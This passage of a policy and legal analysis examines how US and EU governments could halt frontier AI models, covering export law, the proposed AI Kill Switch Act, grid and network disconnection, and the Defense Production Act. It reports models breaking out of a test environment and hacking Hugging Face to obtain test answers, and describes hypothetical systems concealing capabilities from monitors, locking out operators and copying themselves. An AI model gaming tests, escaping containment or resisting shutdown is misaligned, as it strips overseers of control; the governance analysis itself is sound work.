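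IEEPA suits AI emergencies that come from abroad much better than domestic ones. If a foreign state had stolen a model's weights, the president could forbid American cloud companies to rent that state the chips to run the model. If an American company lost control of a system on its own chips in Ohio, the threat would not come from abroad and the property might not be foreign. SoftBank's hardware at two of OpenAI's American sites might satisfy the foreign-property condition, but the president would still have to show a foreign threat.

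The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so there is a precedent for banning the provision of a model to particular foreigners. However, the Berman Amendment to IEEPA forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's written answers. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker legal basis for the June order than export law.

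In February 2026 the Supreme Court made broad readings of IEEPA harder to defend. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* it held, by six votes to three, that the statute does not authorize tariffs, rejecting the government's argument that the power to "regulate" imports includes the power to tax them. Three justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before letting the executive claim a power of vast economic or political importance. The other three reached the same result from an ordinary reading of the text.

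Under the ruling, a president can still do what the statute plainly permits, such as prohibit a defined transaction with a foreign party. But the ruling weakens the argument that the power to "regulate" includes making an American company stop training on American chips. A challenger could use the same reasoning against a broad reading of "export" in the export-control laws, since deciding who may use the most advanced AI is also a power of great economic importance. However, the first of the tariffs had been in force for about a year when the Court ruled, so a halt that courts eventually strike down could easily outlast the emergency.

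### Requests without an order

Officials can also ask a developer to limit access to a model instead of ordering it to. On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Spencer Fane reports that OpenAI did this at the government's request. Before the Fable dispute, Anthropic cut off a global telecom company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls, a source close to the company said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

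The request to withdraw Fable failed, perhaps because withdrawal would cost Anthropic far more than dropping one customer. OpenAI then had a recent example of what might happen if it refused a request. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios. Kessler made a similar point when he reminded developers that his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. The Pentagon had also backed a request with a legal threat in February, when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

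The government also has an official voluntary program, created by Executive Order 14409 on June 2, in which developers would let it examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order states explicitly that it does not create mandatory licensing. The administration had until August 1 to decide which models the program would cover, and the law firm Spencer Fane found no public confirmation that it had done so by then.

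A request can cover anything, including a training run that no export rule applies to. But the company may refuse, or may agree and quietly do less than it promised, and a chip owner such as Oracle would want a written order anyway. On June 12 more than four hours passed between the phone call and the letter, so officials who expect a refusal would save time by having the letter ready before they call.

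### The European Union's powers

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a statute that lets a regulator take an AI model off the market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company or its data centers are.

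A developer could withdraw from the European market without switching its model off. It could block users in Europe and serve everyone else from the same buildings, perhaps including buildings in Europe. Blocking users by country is also much easier than what Lutnick demanded, because a user's internet connection shows roughly where they are but not their nationality.

The Commission has little power over training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a model still in training would usually fit that description. The Commission may still hear about a large training run, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10^25 operations to train, a level that frontier models passed long ago.

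### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed a US government power specifically to order AI shutdowns. Lieu introduced their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9917. The bill's July 13 text would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it.

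The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, valued at market cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to third parties and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary would have to revisit these definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop serving a model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. In writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model or moving customers to an earlier version.

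The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. An order requires a finding that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its makers did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
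- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behavior in a controlled environment.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model weights, tell users what was happening as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the agency would then check. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

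A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion in June, so a month of defiance would cost it less than a tenth of one percent of its value. The secretary could impose the fine only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. To force a company to obey within days, the secretary would probably have to ask the attorney general to seek a court order.

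It is unclear whether the secretary could use the bill to stop an unreleased model in training. Such a model may already have used $100 million of computing, which would meet the first threshold, but its developer must also meet the definition of a covered company, which refers to one that offers "such technology" to third parties and earns revenue from it. If "such technology" means the particular model, the secretary has no power over an unreleased one, because it has no customers or revenue. If it means covered systems in general, a developer like OpenAI qualifies because of the products it already sells, and an incident involving an unreleased model could support an order.

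The testing exclusion creates a second problem, because dangerous behavior in an unreleased model usually appears first in tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased prototype, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers this incident, which began in structured testing but included a break-in on another company's servers. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) uses the episode to argue for the bill, so Lieu presumably thinks that such an escape should count, but a company's lawyers could argue from the bill's wording that it does not.

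Without those two obstacles, the secretary could probably order a training halt. The bill lists only actions that affect running models and user access, but these are examples of what an order "may include", so a proportionate order could go further. The bill does not, however, require companies to maintain a switch to stop training. The secretary could not halt a run that has caused no incident, however alarming its laboratory results. The bill also does not seem to cover a company like Oracle when it only rents out the chips, although Oracle could enforce a halt if the developer refused.

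The bill wouldn't have authorized the June shutdown either, because Fable did what Amazon's researchers asked when they tested it. Theft of the weights by a person wouldn't trigger the bill, and misuse would probably trigger it only after people had died or losses had reached $100 million. The bill is aimed at loss of control and leaves most other AI emergencies to existing law.

H.R. 9917 is still a bill, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will then control both houses. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that any AI law will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

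### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block the deployment of dangerous models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November 2026 outline for legislation, would also let the government block training runs it considers too risky. The government could then act before there was a product to withdraw or finished weights to steal.

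The outline would also require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. A "speed limit" would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh.

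The evaluators may matter as much as the power to block. Under H.R. 9917, the government would rely on the company to report an incident within 15 days. An evaluator on site could see worrying results during the training run. Someone would still have to decide from partial tests and forecasts that the model was too dangerous to finish, and the developer would probably dispute both the tests and the forecasts.

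Amodei opposes a general pause because he considers it infeasible and thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the established companies that helped to write them. Rules on this scale would be easier for Anthropic to follow than for a small rival, but a power to block risky training would mainly affect the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic.

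### Should the government have a standing power to halt AI?

The first argument for a standing power is that it would make companies and officials prepare before an emergency. A company that has to build and maintain graduated controls can respond with something less than a total shutdown. Anthropic couldn't do that in June because it had no way to separate the users the order covered from the rest. A statute would also settle in advance who gives the order, what evidence must be preserved and how the company can appeal. According to Lieu's office, the models that attacked Hugging Face roamed the internet for four days. Officials who started looking for a legal basis only after discovering a similar incident would lose more time.

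Supporters can also argue that the government has already shut down a frontier model without a statute written for the purpose, so Congress is choosing between a halt power with rules and one without them. Anthropic, the only company to have had a model shut down this way, takes roughly this position. It called the June order disproportionate and in the same statement endorsed a power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent, fair process. The argument is weaker for H.R. 9917 than for a broader law, because that bill would leave the Commerce Department's export letters as they are, and a secretary who found the new procedure inconvenient could still use them.

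Opponents doubt that anyone can write the rules well. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 names a decision-maker, so the first objection applies to it less, but its trigger is still a problem. The bill counts a system acting against instructions in any "high-stakes context" as a loss-of-control scenario, and it doesn't define that phrase. AI models often misread or ignore instructions, and a hospital or a bank could count as high-stakes, so a secretary who wanted to use the power could find a pretext in most weeks. The scope of a shutdown is also unsettled, as the question of unreleased models shows.

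A vague trigger makes an order to stop easier to abuse. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever anyone reports a vulnerability. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon when the June letter arrived, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, which, if true, would explain the difference in treatment. H.R. 9917 would add a report to Congress and court review, but the model would stay off in the meantime, and a few weeks offline could do a company lasting damage even if it won.

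Mistaken shutdowns are the other main worry. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people and gained almost nothing. The think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems while Chinese competitors gained ground. Supporters of a standing power can reply that slowing a model, or moving customers to an earlier version, would have made the same mistake much less harmful, and that officials who wait for certainty will sometimes wait too long. The second argument is stronger if a late halt would fail, because officials can lift a mistaken shutdown after 18 days but may not be able to recall a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

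An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a mandatory shutdown mechanism would give attackers a new weakness to exploit. It compares the bill, H.R. 9917, to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan to build government access into encrypted phones. The comparison is only partly fair, because the bill leaves the switch with the company, and developers can already turn off their own models. Still, a standard mechanism that many companies had to install would attract attackers, and a hacker who gained access to it could take down every service that depended on the model. The article instead recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability. Those measures might prevent some emergencies, but they wouldn't help an official during one.

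Every power described here also assumes that the company can carry out the order. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with the kind of scenario that inspired the bill, in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. In that case, the company's executives could receive a valid order and agree with it but be unable to comply. Someone would then have to cut the servers' power or network connections.

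## Cutting off electricity and network connections

Developers are trying to make their own shutdown controls more reliable. OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedures after its models broke into Hugging Face and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But if a company refuses a shutdown order or its controls fail, officials would have to turn to the firms that supply its electricity and network connections.

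In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. They consider grid disconnection a weak fallback at best, and think the realistic way to force an unwilling company to comply is through the courts.

### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

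The paper arranges the possible responses on a ladder. Disconnection from the grid comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system's activity | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its passwords and keys voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
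| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, the data center's landlord | Officials miss a connection, or lack a suitable law |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system also has computing abroad |

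A capable system might also work against the people trying to stop it at any of these steps.

The paper's main example is deliberately modest, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. The system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. The license gave the developer no control over the adapted model or the servers, so the developer can't switch the system off. Officials can identify the hardware, so cutting its power is worth considering.

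Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail. These include difficulty finding the hardware, backup power on the site, and uncertainty about the law and about which institution would act. Their paper is about the smaller sites that serve models. A cluster the size of Abilene would be easier to find, but it may have its own power plant, and the legal uncertainty is the same.

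### From the order to the breaker

If OpenAI and Oracle both failed to stop a run at Stargate Abilene, officials could decide to cut the power. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, doesn't own the high-voltage breakers, so its control room would instruct the company that owns the transmission line, whose staff can open them remotely. Lancium, the landowner, may control other breakers closer to the buildings. Opening a breaker takes seconds once whoever controls it agrees.

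The line company's lawyers would first want to know which law required the company to cut off the data center. A utility serves its customers under a contract and a tariff, which is a published set of terms that the state regulator approves or oversees. These terms usually let the utility disconnect a customer for unpaid bills after a notice period, for a dangerous electrical fault, or on a lawful government order. A dangerous computer program does not count as an electrical fault, and a utility that cut off such a large customer on an informal request could face a very large claim for damages.

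A state regulator could add a clause to a utility's tariff that requires it to disconnect a data center when a named official orders it. Regulators already write special terms for data centers. In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that makes AEP Ohio's new data center customers pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. But changing a tariff normally involves notice and hearings, so a regulator would have to add the clause before an emergency.

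### How long a site can run without the grid

When grid power is cut, batteries take over at once. They usually last a few minutes, which is enough time for diesel generators to start. Many data centers store enough diesel for a day or two, and the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours' worth for its ratings. Trucks can refill the tanks, so officials would also have to stop fuel deliveries to keep a data center shut down.

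Gas turbines can run for as long as the pipeline supplies them. Abilene's ten turbines have a permitted capacity of about 360 megawatts, enough for roughly a third of the site. OpenAI might have to restart its run on fewer chips, but the run could continue. To end it, officials would also need the pipeline company to close a valve, which would involve another contract and perhaps another regulator. In Texas, the Railroad Commission oversees pipelines that stay within the state, while the Public Utility Commission oversees electricity.

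An order to cut grid power would have very different effects at different sites. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had left out on-site generators and battery backup for the chips at Fairwater Atlanta because the local grid was reliable enough, so opening the grid breakers there should stop the chips immediately. The same order would not stop the chips at the planned Stargate site in Shackelford County, which will have no grid connection.

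### What a sudden loss of load does to the grid

A power grid has to match generation to demand from second to second. If a very large customer suddenly disconnects, power plants briefly produce too much, and the frequency and voltage rise. Large swings can damage equipment or cause other plants and customers to disconnect.

On July 10, 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia accidentally tested how the grid handles a sudden loss of data center demand. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Data centers using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own power, and the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz. POWER's *Ride-Through* reports that the customers' own protective equipment disconnected all of them, not the utility. It cites an investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes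 reliability rules for the grid. A similar loss of demand followed in February 2025.

A much larger incident occurred on July 22, 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C., reports that a line failure led data centers using 2,970 megawatts to disconnect from the grid. This raised the voltage, and another 1,099 megawatts of load disconnected about a minute later. PJM puts the overall drop at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest it has experienced. The timeline in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a peak frequency of 60.092 hertz. PJM told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

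These events suggest that the eastern grid could withstand the loss of any cluster now operating. Colossus 2, the largest, can draw somewhere between 1,500 and 1,900 megawatts including cooling, about half of what PJM lost. The Texas grid is smaller and largely separate from its neighbors, and ERCOT has estimated that the grid could safely lose about 2,600 megawatts at once. Cutting off Abilene alone would stay under that limit, but officials who wanted to disconnect several Texas sites should do it in stages. They should also warn the grid operator first, so that power plants can reduce their output and a change in voltage doesn't cause unrelated data centers to switch to their generators.

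The data centers that left the Virginia grid had moved to backup power. Colgan and colleagues also cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Disconnecting a data center can therefore disturb the grid for everyone else without stopping the data center's computing.

NERC is now writing rules for these customers. Its first standards are due by December 31, 2026, and rules on staying connected through minor disturbances should follow in 2027. According to Wharton, the draft procedures would also make owners and operators register any computing site of at least 50 megawatts that connects to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC wants the register for reliability, but officials could also use it to find out whom to call at most large clusters. Like other grid records, it would not include sites with no grid connection.

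### Electricity laws written for shortages

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the federal government's main emergency power over electricity. When demand jumps or electricity runs short, the energy secretary can order the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" that would best meet the emergency. The Energy Department used this authority in 39 events from 2000 to October 1, 2026, 23 of which involved weather, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*.

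In January 2026 the Department of Energy began applying section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to data centers' backup generators. Ahead of Winter Storm Fern, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to prepare to use the generators. On January 24 the department authorized ERCOT to direct backup generation at data centers and other large customers as a last resort before blackouts (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c): ERCOT 202-26-01*, 2026). It issued orders for PJM and the utility Duke Energy two days later. Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* that the orders could force data centers onto diesel power and put grid reliability ahead of air pollution rules.

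The department gave PJM the same authority during heat waves in May and July. On July 2, PJM warned large customers to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of PJM's territory. PJM never had to give the instruction, but the warning shows that a grid operator can quickly reach many data centers and ask them to leave the grid. An official planning a halt could use the same contacts.

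These orders are meant to free up electricity for homes, not to halt computing. A data center leaves the grid and keeps computing on its own generators. The July order, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), also exempts generators that serve critical needs, including those at defense facilities. A cluster doing military work might try to claim that exemption.

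The secretary would find it hard to justify using section 202(c) to deny a cluster all power, including the output of its own generators. The statute allows an emergency to arise from "other causes", and a lawyer might argue that a dangerous AI system is one of them. But the causes it lists are problems with the supply of electricity, and the remedies are ways to supply it. The argument would be stronger if the AI system were attacking the grid, and a separate provision, section 215A, lets the secretary order emergency measures once the president declares a grid security emergency. In a war, section 202(c) would be more useful for keeping a cluster running, because the secretary could order a utility to deliver power to it.

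Texas has come closer to requiring a physical off switch. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires customers that use at least 75 megawatts and connect after December 31, 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT has to impose blackouts. In a grid emergency, ERCOT can also, after reasonable notice, tell large customers with backup generation to use it or reduce their demand. The law was written to keep data centers from causing blackouts for everyone else, so it gives nobody the right to cut off a customer because of what it is computing. The equipment requirement doesn't apply to customers that connected earlier, which probably includes much of Abilene. But where the switch exists, a governor or a judge with some other legal basis could order the utility to use it.

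Governors' powers are worded more broadly. Texas law defines a disaster to include a "cybersecurity event", and once the governor declares one, the state can commandeer private property if it pays compensation. A governor can sign such a declaration within an hour and has state police to enforce it. But legislators wrote these laws mainly for storms, fires, riots and epidemics, and the wording varies by state. A company would argue that a system still confined to its own servers had not caused a disaster. Colgan and colleagues' conclusion covers both state and federal officials, so they evidently don't think anyone should rely on these powers. And if the energy secretary ordered a utility to keep supplying a site the governor wanted to cut off, the federal order would normally prevail.

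### Disconnecting the network

Cutting a site's network connections stops users from reaching any model served from that site and prevents anyone from sending the model weights out over the internet. It leaves the chips, cooling and stored files intact and has little effect on the grid. A training run confined to one campus could continue, because its chips exchange data over the campus's own cables, but a run linked across several sites would stall.

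A large data center usually has fiber connections from several carriers, which enter by different routes so that one accident can't isolate it. Colgan and colleagues warn that blocking every path means contacting many private companies. Missing one cable could matter a great deal, since a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry two terabytes, the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights, in under three minutes. The quickest method is probably to have someone inside unplug every cable where it enters the building. If Oracle is going to shut the servers down remotely, it should do so before anyone unplugs the cables, because it needs the network to send the command.

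The obvious federal law is section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934, which gives the president emergency powers over radio and wire communications. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) note in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that subsection (c) lets the president seize or shut down electronic "devices", possibly including computers and servers, in a national emergency. They think the government is unlikely to use this power for AI.

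The text gives that reading little support. The president may close radio stations, as well as devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added those words in 1951, when it worried that enemy bombers could navigate by American radio signals. A server emits some radiation, but a pilot couldn't navigate by it.

Fiber-optic cables fall more naturally under subsection (d), which covers wire communication. It lets the president close a wire facility, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States. A foreign attack that used a stolen model might meet that condition, but an American company's loss of control over its own system would not, unless the president could connect it to a threat of war.

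### Going to court

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary before the other side can respond. The order binds the company and can bind others who knowingly help it disobey. The government needs a legal claim. It would have one against the firm in the Brown paper's example, because the system is extracting money from its victims and federal law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a continuing fraud.

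The Justice Department used this approach in 2011 against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to steal banking details. A court let the government replace the servers controlling the network and send the infected machines a command to stop. The case could help a government that can already show harm, but its lawyers would have a much weaker argument for stopping a training run that has harmed nobody, even if the test results were alarming.

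Private groups can also ask a court to stop a data center's power supply. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over the gas turbines in Mississippi that power its Colossus 2 data center. The suit alleges that xAI is running more than two dozen mobile turbines, totaling at least 495 megawatts, without the permits required by the Clean Air Act. The NAACP asked the court for civil penalties and an order shutting the turbines down until they have permits. Mississippi regulators had decided that temporary, mobile turbines didn't need permits, but the NAACP argues that the turbines together function as a stationary power plant.

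On June 16 the Justice Department moved to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the suit threatened national security by seeking to cut off power for AI that supports military operations. It said xAI's model, Grok, was one of only three that could support "mission critical operations", including the selection of targets in the war with Iran.

Coleman (2026), in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, explains why the Justice Department's motion in the private pollution suit against xAI is unusual. The government normally stops such a suit by showing that it is already pursuing the violation itself, which the Clean Air Act expressly allows. But neither Mississippi nor the Environmental Protection Agency was suing xAI. The Justice Department instead claimed a general discretion to decide that the law should not be enforced in a particular case. It likened its position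 to a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let it dismiss private suits under the False Claims Act. Coleman finds that comparison weak, partly because the False Claims Act expressly allows dismissal over the private party's objection and the Clean Air Act does not.

If the government later wanted to halt a model at Colossus 2, the company's lawyers could quote against it the Justice Department's statement in the motion that keeping Grok available is a matter of "paramount national security". The government could answer that circumstances had changed, but it would have to persuade a judge quickly. The motion also suggests that the Pentagon might disagree with whichever agency wanted the halt, and they would have to settle that before anyone went to court.

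### Building the means to halt in advance

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. H.R. 9917, for example, relies on the company's own shutdown controls. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett and colleagues, deals with the practical side by listing measures that would let governments restrict AI work and rating how close each is to being usable.

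They see no technological hurdle to several of the most important measures for large clusters. Governments could track chips through manufacturers and distributors, inspect data centers periodically, and keep inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras on site. Governments could also have controls installed in the data center, such as switches that turn off the chips or limits on the connections between them. Training depends on those connections far more than serving models to users does, so a government could in principle slow training without interrupting every user.

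Concentrating AI chips in a few declared data centers gets a middle rating because it would take significant effort. Controls built into the chips, including ones that report a chip's location, get the lowest rating, as does monitoring software, which may be easier to evade than other methods. If these ratings are right, a government that wanted a shutdown capability soon would do better to put people, cameras and switches in known buildings than to wait for new chips.

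For an emergency, Barnett and colleagues also propose ways to trace a system to its hardware, for instance through its internet address, and stricter identity checks by cloud and financial companies so that the system can't easily obtain more computing or money. They suggest automatic safeguards in stock markets, power grids and supply chains to limit the damage while officials look for the hardware. Their last-resort ideas, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid to stop a system that has spread far beyond data centers, are still subjects for research.

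An emergency agency could do some of the preparation without new technology or legislation. For each large cluster, it could list the breakers, gas valves, fuel suppliers and fiber entrances, the companies that control them, and the law that would support an order to each company. It could also draft the court papers.

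## Directing private computing capacity under the Defense Production Act

In a war or after a large cyberattack, officials might want to keep a cluster running and use its chips themselves, but the owner may have rented them all out. Congress faced a similar problem during the Korean War, when the armed forces were competing with civilian buyers for metals and factory time, and it passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to deal with it.

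The DPA lets the government put its orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, but no longer lets it take the company's property. The original Title II allowed the president to requisition equipment and facilities, but that power ended in 1953. Three of the original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII includes the power to demand information. Occupying a data center requires a different law, such as the one that allows seizure of plants that refuse defense orders.

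### How a priority-rated order works

Before an agency can use Title I to support a program, someone has to determine in writing that the program is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A 2012 executive order assigns this decision to the defense secretary for military programs, the energy secretary for energy, and the homeland security secretary for nearly everything else. The Act defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so responding to an AI-driven attack on hospitals or the power grid would probably qualify.

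The agency then places a rated order, which is an ordinary purchase order that also includes a priority rating, a specific delivery date, an authorized signature, and a statement that the company must follow the Commerce Department's priorities regulation. Orders rated DO take priority over all unrated orders, and orders rated DX, a rating the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent programs, take priority over both.

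A company that receives a priority order under the Defense Production Act has to accept it even if fully booked, rescheduling other customers if necessary. Rozenshtein calls this queue-jumping and notes that the Pentagon regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. An order for most of a training cluster would be unusual mainly for its size.

The regulation lets companies refuse some orders. A company that can't meet the delivery date must say so and offer the earliest date it can. Unless the Commerce Department overrides the refusal, a company may also refuse if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, if it doesn't supply what the buyer wants, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years.

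The own-use exception could affect which clusters the government can use quickly. Oracle rents out the chips at Abilene and would have to accept an order for their use. Meta uses its Prometheus cluster itself, so if it hasn't rented computing to anyone in the past two years, it could refuse an order until the Commerce Department directed it to accept. SpaceXAI has rented part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic and Cursor, and would probably have to accept orders up to the share it has rented out.

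A company normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the agency can shorten the deadline to 12 hours, or to six if the disaster has already happened. If the order omits the emergency wording, the normal deadlines apply.

Willfully disobeying a rated order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to Oracle, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

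A company that obeys an order under the Act is protected from lawsuits by its other customers. Section 707 bars damages for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A federal appeals court relied on this section in 1976, when Eastern Air Lines sued an aircraft maker over planes delayed by priority military work for the Vietnam War. A rated order would therefore give Oracle the written protection it would want before cutting off OpenAI. The Supreme Court held in 1996, in a case about Agent Orange, that the government does not promise to reimburse a company that loses such a lawsuit anyway.

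### Allocation

Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. Unlike a rated order, which is a purchase, an allocation can change who gets what without the government buying anything.

The Commerce Department's regulation describes three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. For example, it might require every large cloud company to keep 10 percent of its chips free for the government during a war. An allotment caps how much of something a company may use for a given purpose. A directive requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions, and can make it stop producing an item or divert a facility to other work.

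The government needs stronger grounds for allocation than for a rated order. The Commerce Department's policy is to use allocation only when rated orders can't meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting that market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

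The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) and Dodge's *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (2024) both treat those scarcity findings as a condition for any use of Title I. But the statute's text requires them only for controlling the civilian market, so an order for one cluster probably doesn't need them. A cautious lawyer could have them drafted anyway, since AI chips have been scarce for years.

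Almost nobody has tested the allocation power in court. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents had barely used it between those two periods.

### Demands for information

Title VII lets the president require reports, examine records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the Act. President Biden relied on it in his 2023 executive order on AI. Besides the reports on large clusters, the order required developers to report to the government on their training runs, their safety test results, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. Republicans called this overreach, and the order is no longer in force.

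Title VII still gives the president the power to ask Oracle or Amazon which customer is using which building. Officials would have to define the scope and purpose of the demand and check that no other agency already had the answer. The information would help them address a Title I order to the right company, but they couldn't use Title VII itself to stop or redirect a cluster.

### Half a cluster for 60 days

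Suppose Dunmore's Nebraska cluster has 200,000 H100-equivalents, all rented to Larch for a training run. After a cyberattack, the Army wants half of them for 60 days to search military software for flaws. It sends Dunmore a rated order for the capacity, beginning in two weeks, at Dunmore's regular price.

Dunmore has no obvious ground to refuse, because renting out chips is its business. It picks 100,000 chips in one part of the site, so that the Army can have a separate network, and tells Larch to clear them. Larch saves its unfinished weights and restarts on the other half. Its training run is about 30 days behind by the time the Army leaves. If Larch can't get its software to work on the smaller cluster, the run stops.

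Larch probably can't recover its losses. Section 707 protects Dunmore from liability, though the rental contract may excuse Larch from paying for chips it didn't get. A claim against the government would also be weak. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate, and in 1923 the Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* that a customer whose order went unfilled had no right to compensation.

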